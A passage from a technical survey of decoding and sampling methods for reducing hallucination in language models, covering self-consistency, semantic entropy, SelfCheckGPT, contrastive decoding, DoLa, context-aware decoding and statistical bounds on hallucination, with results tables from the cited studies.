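where y_1 to y_n are the sampled texts and G measures how well y′ agrees with each of them. Suppose four samples say that someone was born in Leeds in 1931, in Leeds in 1934, in York in 1931 and in Hull in 1950. No two match exactly. If G counts shared details with the other samples, "Leeds in 1931" scores 2, "Leeds in 1934" and "York in 1931" score 1 each, and "Hull in 1950" scores 0. The method returns "Leeds in 1931".

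Bertsch and colleagues show that self-consistency is a special case, in which G is 1 if two final answers match and 0 otherwise. If G is instead 1 only if two whole texts are identical, the method becomes a search for the most probable text, which may be empty or repetitive.

The samples used as votes and the candidates for selection can be drawn at different temperatures. Bertsch and colleagues explain that the votes should represent everything the model might write, while the candidates should be good texts. Sampling at T = 1 suits the votes, and a lower temperature can suit the candidates.

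More samples help, but with diminishing returns. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the selected answer and the best possible choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so halving the gap takes four times as many samples. For some structured tasks, *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) describes how to construct the best answer even if no sample contains it.

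The choice of G, the measure used to select an answer, affects factual accuracy. Bertsch and colleagues cite translation research in which selecting outputs with COMET, a learned quality measure, caused more errors in names and numbers because COMET is not sensitive enough to them.

Universal self-consistency hands the comparison to the language model. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, sampled eight responses, put them all in a new prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. On TruthfulQA, the questions that invite common misconceptions, a separate model rated these percentages of answers as truthful:

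| Model | Greedy | One random sample | Selection from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L (T = 0.6) | 62.1 | 62.9 | 67.7 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (T = 1) | 79.8 | 80.6 | 82.5 |

A random sample was about as truthful as the greedy answer, so the gain came from the selection. The rating model's judgments matched people's about 90–95% of the time, which makes the gain of less than 3 points for gpt-3.5-turbo uncertain.

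On GSM8K, the method nearly matched an ordinary vote, but its accuracy fell when the number of responses rose from 8 to 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble with the longer prompt and did not count well. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) adds that the selection step causes delays and can introduce the model's own biases.

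*Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (Malon and Zhu, 2024) compares samples one sentence at a time. The model samples five versions of the next sentence with top-p sampling at p = 0.9. Each token's score is the number of versions that contain it, and the version with the highest average score becomes the next sentence. The model then continues from that sentence. A name or number that appears in only one version lowers that version's average.

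They tested the method on summaries of news articles, so the results concern faithfulness to the article. Human raters compared sentences by Llama 2 13B:

| Articles | Method | No error | Unsupported by the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | Beam search | 69.0% | 8.5% |
| CNN/DM | Sentence selection | 74.7% | 4.6% |
| XSum | Beam search | 73.9% | 7.7% |
| XSum | Sentence selection | 74.1% | 6.1% |

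The method reduced unsupported sentences on both sets, but the share of XSum summaries without any error hardly changed. Raters also counted phrases such as "Sure!" as errors, and most summaries from every method contained one. The automatic measures gave conflicting results. Sentence selection scored best on one measure in every test, while beam search scored best on another for Mistral 7B on both sets.

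### Disagreement as a warning sign

If a model knows an answer, it should give that answer repeatedly, whereas guesses tend to vary. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K was closely related to the share of responses that agreed with the most common answer. OpenAI ran a similar test when it released SimpleQA in 2024, asking models each question 100 times. Answers that came up more often were more likely to be right. In their calibration experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues also used how often an answer came up as a measure of confidence.

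Counting identical texts would overstate the disagreement, because a model can word one answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addressed this by comparing meanings:

1. The model answers a question ten times at T = 1.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
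3. Software adds up the probability p of each group and calculates the entropy, −Σ p ln p.

In one of their examples, they asked a model for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. If six of ten answers were G12C and four were G12D, with those shares used as the probabilities, the semantic entropy would be −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, even in different words, and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings.

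The temperature has to be high enough for the samples to differ when the model is uncertain. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, the chance that ten samples all agree is 0.6% at T = 1, 16% at T = 0.25 and 84% at T = 0.1. With greedy decoding, the samples would always agree, so every question would seem certain. Farquhar and colleagues therefore took the answer itself from a separate response at T = 0.1 and used the ten samples at T = 1 only to judge it.

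Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers better than two other methods in tests of six open models on five sets of questions, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and mathematics. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

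Grouping answers by meaning can fail. A model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in one response and "1 October 1998" in others. The method treated these as two different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. They generated questions that each claim would answer, had GPT-4 answer every question three more times, and averaged the entropy. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but a single paragraph required several questions and many extra answers.

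SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, also compares a text with further samples from the same model and treats details that vary as suspect. The simplest of its several variants counts words. In the version that *SelfCheck-Eval* describes, a word's estimated probability is (its count + 1) / (total words + vocabulary size), so a date that appears in the original text but in few of the samples gets a low value.

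*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) compares two SelfCheckGPT variants with a new method, which turns the names, numbers and other key facts in a text into questions and has a model answer them at a low temperature. The paper reports AUC-PR, a score that is 1 for perfect detection and depends on how common errors are, so scores on different sets of questions cannot be compared. On biographies, the SelfCheckGPT variant that asks a language model to compare the texts scored 0.92 and 0.90 with two models, while the new method scored 0.86 and 0.85. On three sets of factual questions, the new method scored higher than that variant in three of six comparisons, lower in two and the same in one.

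Agreement can be misleading on hard questions. In Bahuguna's experiment, the answers with the highest agreement were right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-3-8B, they were right 28.6% of the time, less often than the answers with the lowest agreement. He also tried accepting the leading answer if at least six of eight responses agreed and otherwise taking a vote over 64 responses. This cut the average number of responses for Qwen from 64 to about 40 but did not improve accuracy.

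### A test of confidence without random sampling

A model's confidence can also show at a temperature of 0. Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, take the greedy answer, then make the model answer again while blocking words that would bring it too close to the first. Asked for the capital of France with "Paris" blocked, a Llama model kept giving variants of the name, including "Par-ee". Asked which US state was the last to bring back alcohol after Prohibition, it switched from Mississippi to Utah after two blocked attempts.

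Abdeen and colleagues trained a small classifier to turn this resistance into a score, using six measurements such as the number of blocked tokens and their probabilities. The training data was 1,300 trivia questions with known answers. On 3,600 other questions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.747 with Llama 2 7B and 0.785 with Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.719 and 0.721 for semantic entropy.

The comparison favours diversion decoding because it was trained and tested on questions from the same set, while semantic entropy uses no training questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that another trained detector became less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Diversion decoding also needs the model's token probabilities, so it does not work with services that hide them.

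### Flagging an error and correcting it

A warning allows a system to abstain, but it does not supply the right answer. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a detector flags 20 of its answers, of which 15 are wrong. If the system abstains on those 20, its wrong answers fall from 30 to 15, and 81% of the answers it still gives are right. Its accuracy over all 100 questions falls from 70% to 65%, because it withholds five right answers.

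Disagreement among sampled answers can reveal errors that a vote would accept. When the right answer has a probability of 30% and two wrong answers have 50% and 20%, a vote over 40 responses is wrong 93% of the time. The semantic entropy is 1.03, which is high enough to suggest that the system should abstain. If a wrong answer instead has a probability of 99%, nearly every sample repeats it, and semantic entropy doesn't detect the error either.

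The methods also differ in cost:

| Method | Typical cost per question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 5 to 40 responses | An answer |
| Universal self-consistency | 8 responses and a selection step | An answer |
| Sentence selection | 5 versions of every sentence | A longer text |
| Semantic entropy | 10 responses in addition to the answer, and the grouping | A warning |
| SelfCheckGPT | About 10 responses | A warning |
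| Diversion decoding | 2 responses, with 3.6 times the tokens of one | A warning |

### Facts that never appear in 1,000 answers

Sampling can only find an answer that the model produces. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested how much factual knowledge sampling misses as a result. The study put roughly 1,700 questions to each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions covered people's spouses, product makers, book authors and musicians' record labels. For each question, the study took one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at T = 1.

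They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state and estimates whether a proposed answer is right. The average percentages of correct answers were:

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2 |
| A random sample | 13.3 |
| A vote over 1,000 samples | 22.0 |
| The most probable sample | 22.3 |
| The sample that the probe ranked highest | 23.7 |
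| A perfect choice among the samples | 44.3 |

The 8-point gap between greedy decoding and a random sample is much larger than in most earlier tests of short answers. Voting recovered the loss, but voting over 1,000 samples scored less than 1 point higher than a single greedy answer. With PaLM, voting over 40 samples had added 18 points on school mathematics.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For these questions, Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the list by hand. The probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one in 9% of all questions. If the samples had included those answers, choosing with the probe would have raised accuracy from 23.7% to 32.0%.

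One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B assigned a probability of 76% to the answer "BMW", about 1% to "Volvo" and almost zero to "Volvo Buses". The probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" first. When Gekhman and colleagues prompted the model to judge whether "Volvo Buses" was right, it assigned "True" a probability of 98%, but it did the same for "BMW Group".

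More samples would rarely help in such cases. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, and a single appearance would not win a vote.

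## Decoding methods that change which word ranks first

Some decoding methods change which token ranks first, so they can turn a wrong greedy answer into a right one without retraining the model. The best known are contrastive decoding, DoLa and context-aware decoding. By contrast, lowering the temperature keeps tokens in the same order, and top-p and factual-nucleus sampling only remove the lowest-ranked ones. On recent models, context-aware decoding still makes answers more faithful to a supplied document when the document contradicts what the model learned. DoLa produced large gains in truthfulness on models released in 2023, but these gains have mostly not appeared on newer models.

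### One calculation with three sources

All three methods calculate two sets of probabilities for the next token and favour tokens that do better in the first set than in the second. The first set comes from the model as usual. The second serves as a reference, and each method takes it from a different source:

- Contrastive decoding uses a smaller, weaker model that reads the same text.
- DoLa uses an earlier stage of the same model's calculation.
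- Context-aware decoding uses the same model without the supplied document.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model wrongly ranks "Sydney" first. With invented numbers, the two sets might look like this:

| Token | Model | Reference | Model divided by reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Canberra | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Melbourne | 9.99% | 20% | 0.5 |
| Zebra | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 |

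"Zebra" has the highest ratio because both of its probabilities are tiny. Contrastive decoding and DoLa therefore first exclude every token whose probability is less than a fraction α of the top token's. With the usual α = 0.1, the cutoff in this example is 5%, which removes "Zebra" and leaves "Canberra" with the highest ratio.

A gentler version keeps more of the model's own ranking. If p is a token's probability in the model and q is its probability in the reference, the new probability is proportional to

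p × (p / q)^β

where β sets the strength of the contrast. With β = 0.5 and the same exclusion, "Canberra" rises to 62% and "Sydney" falls to 33%. "Canberra" takes the lead as soon as β exceeds about 0.13.

This formula can reorder tokens only because the reference gives them different probabilities. If the reference gave every token the same probability, the formula would be ordinary temperature scaling with T = 1 / (1 + β), which does not change the order.

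Like the softmax formula, this formula has no term for truth. It favors tokens that have a higher probability in the model than in the reference, which can count against an easy fact because the reference also gives it a high probability. For example, when asked for Australia's largest city, the model might give "Sydney" 80% and "Melbourne" 12%, while the reference gives them 90% and 2%. "Melbourne" survives the exclusion, and its ratio is 6, compared with 0.89 for "Sydney", so a method that uses only the ratio picks the wrong city. With β = 0.5, "Sydney" stays ahead.

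### A weaker model as the reference

In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) paired large models with small ones from the same family, such as OPT-13B with OPT-125M. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones, so subtracting the small model's log-probabilities from the large model's should remove these faults.

The exclusion step also keeps contrastive decoding from rejecting easy tokens. After "unic", both models gave about 99% to "orn", which completes "unicorn". Its ratio was therefore close to 1, and many bad tokens had higher ratios. But every other token had less than a tenth of the probability of "orn", so the exclusion step removed them all. With α = 0.1, only one candidate remains whenever the top token has a probability above 91%, and contrastive decoding then makes the same choice as greedy decoding.

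Li and colleagues wanted coherent, fluent text and did not measure factual accuracy. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) applied the gentler formula to LLaMA 65B, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the reference. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose from 51.0% with greedy decoding to 56.8%.

Recall of facts became slightly worse. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. O'Brien and Lewis checked by hand 100 TriviaQA answers from each method that had been marked wrong and found that nearly half were right. Correcting for this raised both methods' TriviaQA scores but left a gap of about 2 points between them.

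The method adds only about 3% to the computation, but its results depend on its settings. With β = 1, LLaMA 65B's score on GSM8K dropped to 44.6%, well below its score with greedy decoding. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter reference model with a 7-billion-parameter one also made results worse than greedy decoding. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning, the method gave no consistent benefit, even in mathematics.

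### An earlier layer as the reference

A language model processes text in a series of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA 7B. Normally only the last layer's output is converted to logits, but software can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used these early predictions as the reference. In its example, which asks for the capital of Washington state, "Seattle" is probable in every layer, while the right answer, "Olympia", gains probability only in the later ones.

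DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", repeats four steps for every token:

1. It reads next-token probabilities from the last layer and from a group of earlier layers.
2. It selects the earlier layer that differs most from the last one. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart.
3. It excludes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability in the last layer.
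4. It divides each remaining token's last-layer probability by its earlier one and rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the shared example, this gives "Canberra" 77% and "Sydney" 14%. DoLa needs no second model, and it increased the time per token by only 1% to 8%. Chuang and colleagues added a penalty for repeated tokens, because the contrast sometimes made the model repeat earlier sentences.

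According to the DoLa paper, the method cannot correct misinformation that a model learned in training, and it did not make a small GPT-2 model more factual. DoLa can also make a model fabricate an answer when it would otherwise have abstained. Asked about the effects of red shoes, LLaMA 33B answered "I have no comment" under greedy decoding, but with DoLa it claimed that red shoes make it harder to hide.

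Steering methods also work without retraining. They alter a model's internal activations as it generates text, which changes how the logits are calculated, so they are not decoding methods.

### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA in two formats. The multiple-choice format compares the probabilities that the model gives to true and false answers, without having it write one. A score called MC2 is the share of that probability that goes to the true answers. In the other format, the model writes an answer, and a version of GPT-3 trained for the task judges whether it is true and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative.

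The table gives the original percentages before and after DoLa:

| LLaMA model | MC2 | Written, true | Written, true and informative | Written, "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 40.6 → 63.8 | 30.4 → 42.1 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| 13B | 43.3 → 64.9 | 38.8 → 48.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| 33B | 49.5 → 62.3 | 62.5 → 56.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| 65B | 46.9 → 64.6 | 50.2 → 54.3 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

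DoLa raised the combined score for written answers by 12 to 17 points. The two smaller models scored higher because they gave more true answers, but the 33B model scored higher because it stopped declining to answer, even though its share of false answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6%.

Contrastive decoding had the opposite effect in the same experiment. LLaMA 33B declined to answer 63% of the questions, which raised its share of true answers to 81.5% but left only 36.7% both true and informative.

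Part of DoLa's multiple-choice gain came from a scoring error. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) found that the original scoring skipped the final rescaling and added up logarithms of ratios as if they were log-probabilities. The logarithm of a ratio can be positive, so a longer answer can score higher just by having more tokens, which cannot happen with log-probabilities because they are never positive. If every token scores +0.5, for example, a four-token answer gets 2 and a ten-token answer gets 5, regardless of content. With correct scoring, LLaMA 7B's MC2 was 52% instead of 64%, still well above the 41% without DoLa.

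On most other models, there was no gain left to explain. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models from seven families, searched for the best settings for each, and got these MC2 scores:

| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 41% | 52% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37% | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 58% | 51% |
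| Qwen 2 72B | 63% | 46% |

The two models with large gains had started with two of the three lowest scores, but the third low scorer, OLMo 7B, stayed at 40%. Pythia lost 3 points on FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers the true continuation of a news text.

### Written answers from a newer model

The scoring error did not affect the written answers in the original experiment. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested those on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged whether each answer was both true and informative. The results on TruthfulQA included these percentages:

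| Method | Questions | Greedy | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 200 | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| DoLa, worst of seven settings | 200 | 61.0 | 58.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Sampling at T = 0.3 | 817 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 200 | 61.0 | 73.0 |

DoLa's losses amount to two to six questions, too few to show that it does harm. But a gain of 12 points, like the one on the first LLaMA models, would probably have been visible. Sun wrote his own version of DoLa because the official code does not run on Llama 3, so differences between the versions could also have affected the results.

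Contrastive decoding again made the model more cautious. The share of true answers rose from 66% to 93%, while the share of informative answers fell from 69% to 61%. When Sun increased the strength of the contrast from 0.1 to 2, the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, and the share of true answers showed no trend. Most settings were tested on only 50 questions.

The results also depend on the judge. GPT-6 Astra accepted 39.4% of the greedy answers, while the original judge accepted 61.1%. Switching to GPT-6 Astra also changed the result for self-critique, in which the model revises its own answer, from a gain of 3.1 points to a loss of 3.9. Sun could not rejudge the reasoning answers because their texts were lost.

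### Whether the model already holds the fact

Supporters of these methods argue that a model often contains the right fact but ordinary decoding fails to output it. Chuang and colleagues examined LLaMA 7B's answer to a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The model's predictions for the name "Wole Soyinka" and the year 1986 were still changing in the last few layers, while its predictions for words such as "was" had settled by the middle layers. The contrast therefore has the most effect on tokens that carry facts.

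Gekhman and colleagues' probe identified some right answers that sampling never produced, which independently supports the first half of the argument. But they trained the probe on examples of right and wrong answers, and DoLa has no such guidance.

Da Silva and colleagues tested whether a model's layers provide the contrast DoLa needs. In the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers were both low in the early layers, then rose sharply at the same layer. Subtracting an early layer therefore favours both about equally. If "Sydney" and "Canberra" each had 0.1% in the early layer and ended at 50% and 40%, their ratios would be 500 and 400, and "Sydney" would stay in front. This is the strongest objection to DoLa, because it would also explain why other settings did not help. There is now better evidence that a model can hold a fact it does not state than that DoLa can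 find that fact.

Contrastive decoding might still work with a different reference model. *PruneCD* (2025) contrasts a model with a copy of itself that has some layers removed, and reports that this produces more factual text than earlier contrastive methods.

Critics also argue that some gains come from excluding improbable tokens and not from the contrast. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) makes this case for models that answer questions about images. Many studies compared contrastive decoding with plain sampling, which does worse than greedy decoding on most such tasks. The exclusion step brings sampling close to greedy decoding, and this alone improved accuracy considerably. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that sampled answers resembled greedy ones more as the exclusion became stricter.

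This objection applies only to gains over sampling. In O'Brien and Lewis' mathematics experiment, contrastive decoding beat greedy decoding. The exclusion step alone improved single samples but not a vote over several. The full method raised the accuracy of a 20-response vote from 68.0% to 74.0%, so the contrast did improve accuracy there, though on reasoning rather than recall.

### The same question without the document

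Context-aware decoding relies on a document for the fact, so the model does not need to have learned it. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA a text stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two", consistent with its older training data.

Their method runs the model twice at each step, once with the document and once without it, and combines the logits as

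(1 + α) × logit with the document − α × logit without it

Here α sets the strength of the contrast, as β does in the earlier formula, and is not the cutoff for excluding tokens. With α = 1, "Canberra" gets 79% and "Sydney" 18% in the shared example. The formula has no exclusion step, so "Zebra" also rises, from 0.01% to 0.5%. Users can apply top-p sampling to the result to remove such tokens.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, which replaces the answer in a passage with another name, and on the unaltered passages. The percentages of answers that exactly matched the passage included these:

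| Model | Altered, ordinary | Altered, context-aware | Unaltered, ordinary | Unaltered, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| OPT 30B | 14.7 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 35.5 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

FLAN-T5, the only one of the three models trained to follow instructions, gained the least and lost accuracy on unaltered passages. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to its training on the unaltered questions.

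Summaries also became more faithful. On XSum, LLaMA 30B's score on an automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 47.7 to 66.4. Both scores came from top-p sampling with p = 0.9, the setting that produced far less faithful summaries than greedy decoding in Wan and colleagues' experiment. The gain over greedy decoding might have been smaller.

### Gains that held and answers that broke

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, repeated the comparison with six post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. Their scores measure word overlap with the passage's answer or, on one test, accuracy:

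| Method | Passages that contradict the model | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Sampling at a lower temperature | 60.5 | 74.9 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Two separate contrasts | 67.4 | 75.5 |

Context-aware decoding raised accuracy by almost 8 points when the passage contradicted what the model had learned, while lowering the temperature made almost no difference. On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding got 7.1% of the answers wrong that sampling had got right.

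In one case, a passage listed "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice" in the cast of a film. Asked who plays the character, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly under sampling but gave "Zooey Rice" with context-aware decoding. This method boosts tokens that are much more probable with the passage than without it, so an answer the model already knows gains little. Suppose the passage raises the right answer from 90% to 95% and a wrong one from 0.1% to 4%. With α = 1, the right answer's weight is 0.95 × 1.06, or about 1.0, and the wrong answer's is 0.04 × 40, or 1.6. The wrong answer therefore ranks first, though contrastive decoding's exclusion step would have removed it.

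*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) introduces a variant meant to prevent such losses. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the variant averaged about 67.7 over both kinds of passage, hardly better than sampling at 67.5.

Lee and colleagues' own method uses two references, one with an unrelated passage in place of the original and one with the original passage plus an instruction to ignore it. The contrast with the second reference matters mainly when the passage conflicts with the model's own answer, so the method can apply that contrast more strongly without spoiling many ordinary answers. It spoiled 3.7% of them, about half as many as context-aware decoding, but took three times as long as sampling. When the passage did not contain the answer and the model was told to reply "unknown", the share of such replies rose from 44.1% to 50.0%.

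These gains are in faithfulness to the supplied document. When a passage has been altered, the answer scored as correct is actually false, so the same methods would make a model repeat a document's errors more reliably. They also have little to correct if a model already follows its documents, as the models in Tighidet and colleagues' experiment mostly did.

### Checking and rewriting during generation

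Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, go beyond a single adjustment of the ranking. Their method scores the text as the model writes it and regenerates the weak parts:

1. Each candidate token gets a score of 0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × probability, where similarity compares the model's internal state for that token with the average for the text so far. Tokens below 0.4 drop out.
2. The remaining tokens form segments, which get scores for their tokens, their smoothness and their fit with the input. The method accepts a segment at 0.75 or above and discards it below 0.55. In between, the model rewrites the weakest token and its neighbours up to three times.
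3. The method assembles segments into a full answer and scores it again. If the answer still fails after two rounds, the output is "cannot answer".

None of these scores is based on checking facts against the world. A false statement could score well if it fits the preceding text, as in the snowballing errors that Zhang and colleagues studied. Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that their method reduces hallucination, but the proof assumes that the token score measures factual error.

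On seven sets of questions with supplied text, the average word-overlap score (F1) rose from 28.3 to 51.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 44.3 to 54.0 for Qwen3-8B. The gain came at a high cost in computation. For the four sets on which Zhu and colleagues measured cost with the Llama model, their figures give these averages:

| Method | Tokens per question | Seconds | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 777 | 10 | 33.2 |
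| Tree of Thought | 3,537 | 54 | 33.4 |
| Predictive Decoding | 8,226 | 96 | 25.9 |
| Guided Decoding | 15,295 | 119 | 33.5 |
| Token-Guard | 12,113 | 113 | 49.9 |

The three methods between the first and last rows also explore or evaluate several lines of reasoning. Guided Decoding used more tokens than Token-Guard and scored 16 points lower, so extra computation cannot fully explain the scores. It does contribute, though, since among the 15 settings that Zhu and colleagues tried, those that allowed more rounds of rewriting generally scored higher and took longer, up to an F1 of 57.3 at 206 seconds per question.

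Another part of the gain comes from Token-Guard's prompts, which specify the form of answer expected in each dataset, such as starting with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" in one medical dataset. Answers in that form score higher on word overlap. On the two datasets used to test the method's parts, removing these prompts lowered the score from 56.2 to 43.9, while Guided Decoding averaged 39.1. If the other methods ran without such prompts, more than two thirds of Token-Guard's lead over Guided Decoding on these datasets came from the prompts.

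Token-Guard uses about as many tokens as writing 15 reasoned answers and choosing among them by vote. Zhu and colleagues' main comparison does not include such a vote, so it does not show whether checking individual tokens is a better use of the computation.

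## What training does to confident errors and abstention

Training determines which answer a model ranks first and how far ahead of the others it is. Some wrong answers are so far ahead that the model usually gives them even when it samples at a moderate temperature. In tests on five pairs of open models, the post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many very confident wrong answers as the base versions. But training can also make "I don't know" the most probable response, which changing the temperature never does.

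### Why a wrong answer can rank first

A model learns from what people write, and people repeat some false beliefs more often than they correct them. TruthfulQA includes questions about such beliefs, for example that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Suppose a model gives the arthritis answer a probability of 60% and the correct answer, that nothing harmful happens, 40%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the false answer's probability to 69%, and greedy decoding returns it every time. Post-training can make the correct answer the more likely one. According to OpenAI, post-training reduces some errors that models copy from their training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

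Association can also make a wrong answer the model's top choice. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with 98.7% confidence. Saskatoon is the province's largest city, but the capital is Regina. In the paper's sample of 500 confident errors, 44% replaced the right answer with something closely related to it and 32% with a better-known example.

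Other errors arise because a model is poorly suited to the question. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when OpenAI asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model processes the word as a few tokens, such as "D" and "EEP", rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

### Facts that appear only once in training

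Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the researcher Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated model must make such errors at a predictable rate. Applied to birthdays, the argument has four steps:

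1. New text contains some birthdays that the training text lacks. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in training is a good estimate of how common these are. If that share is 20%, about 20% of the birthdays in new text will be unfamiliar to the model.
2. A calibrated model writes unfamiliar birthdays about as often as they occur in real text, so they make up about 20% of the birthdays it writes.
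3. Nothing in the training text distinguishes the true ones from the false ones.
4. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of these birthdays are false.

In its simplest form, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ s − m − 300 × F / H − 7 / √n

where s is the share of training facts that appear once, m is the miscalibration, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible false ones and n is the number of training documents. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. With s = 20%, a million documents and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 19.3% of the time.

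For birthdays, this version gives no useful limit. There are only 364 falsehoods for each fact, so the third term alone subtracts 82 percentage points. OpenAI's paper, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with two colleagues, has a better bound for this case. It also covers prompts and "I don't know":

error rate ≥ s − 2 / w − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − m

Here w is the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. With s = 20%, w = 364 and N = 1 billion, the error rate of a calibrated model is at least 19%. The paper describes a calibrated model whose error rate is only slightly above s, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum under the same assumptions.

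Both bounds apply to text sampled from a calibrated distribution, which for a base model means a temperature of about 1. Greedy decoding breaks the calibration, so the bounds no longer guarantee errors. But it does not give the model a birthday it doesn't know, and the model avoids stating a false one only if "I don't know" ranks first.

### Objections to the statistical argument

The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper is stronger than its result, and they caution against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI gives the counterexample of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated. Post-training can similarly reduce hallucination while making a model less calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and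 less so afterwards.

The proof also depends on simplifying assumptions, such as training text without errors and at most one fact per document. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough. The version that avoids this needs a further assumption about how probable the individual facts are.

The argument also does not explain every kind of fabrication. Most publications appear many times in the training text, in reference lists and on their authors' web pages, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, although models often did. They suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, since a model has to store many other kinds of information in the same parameters.

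OpenAI's paper extends the argument beyond rare facts by comparing writing with a classification task. The model is given a list of statements, half valid and half errors, and counts as accepting each one to which it assigns more than a certain probability. The paper proves that the model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate on this list, apart from corrections for miscalibration and for the number of valid answers. The result covers any kind of error, including miscounted letters, but it too applies to base models.

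### Tests that reward guessing

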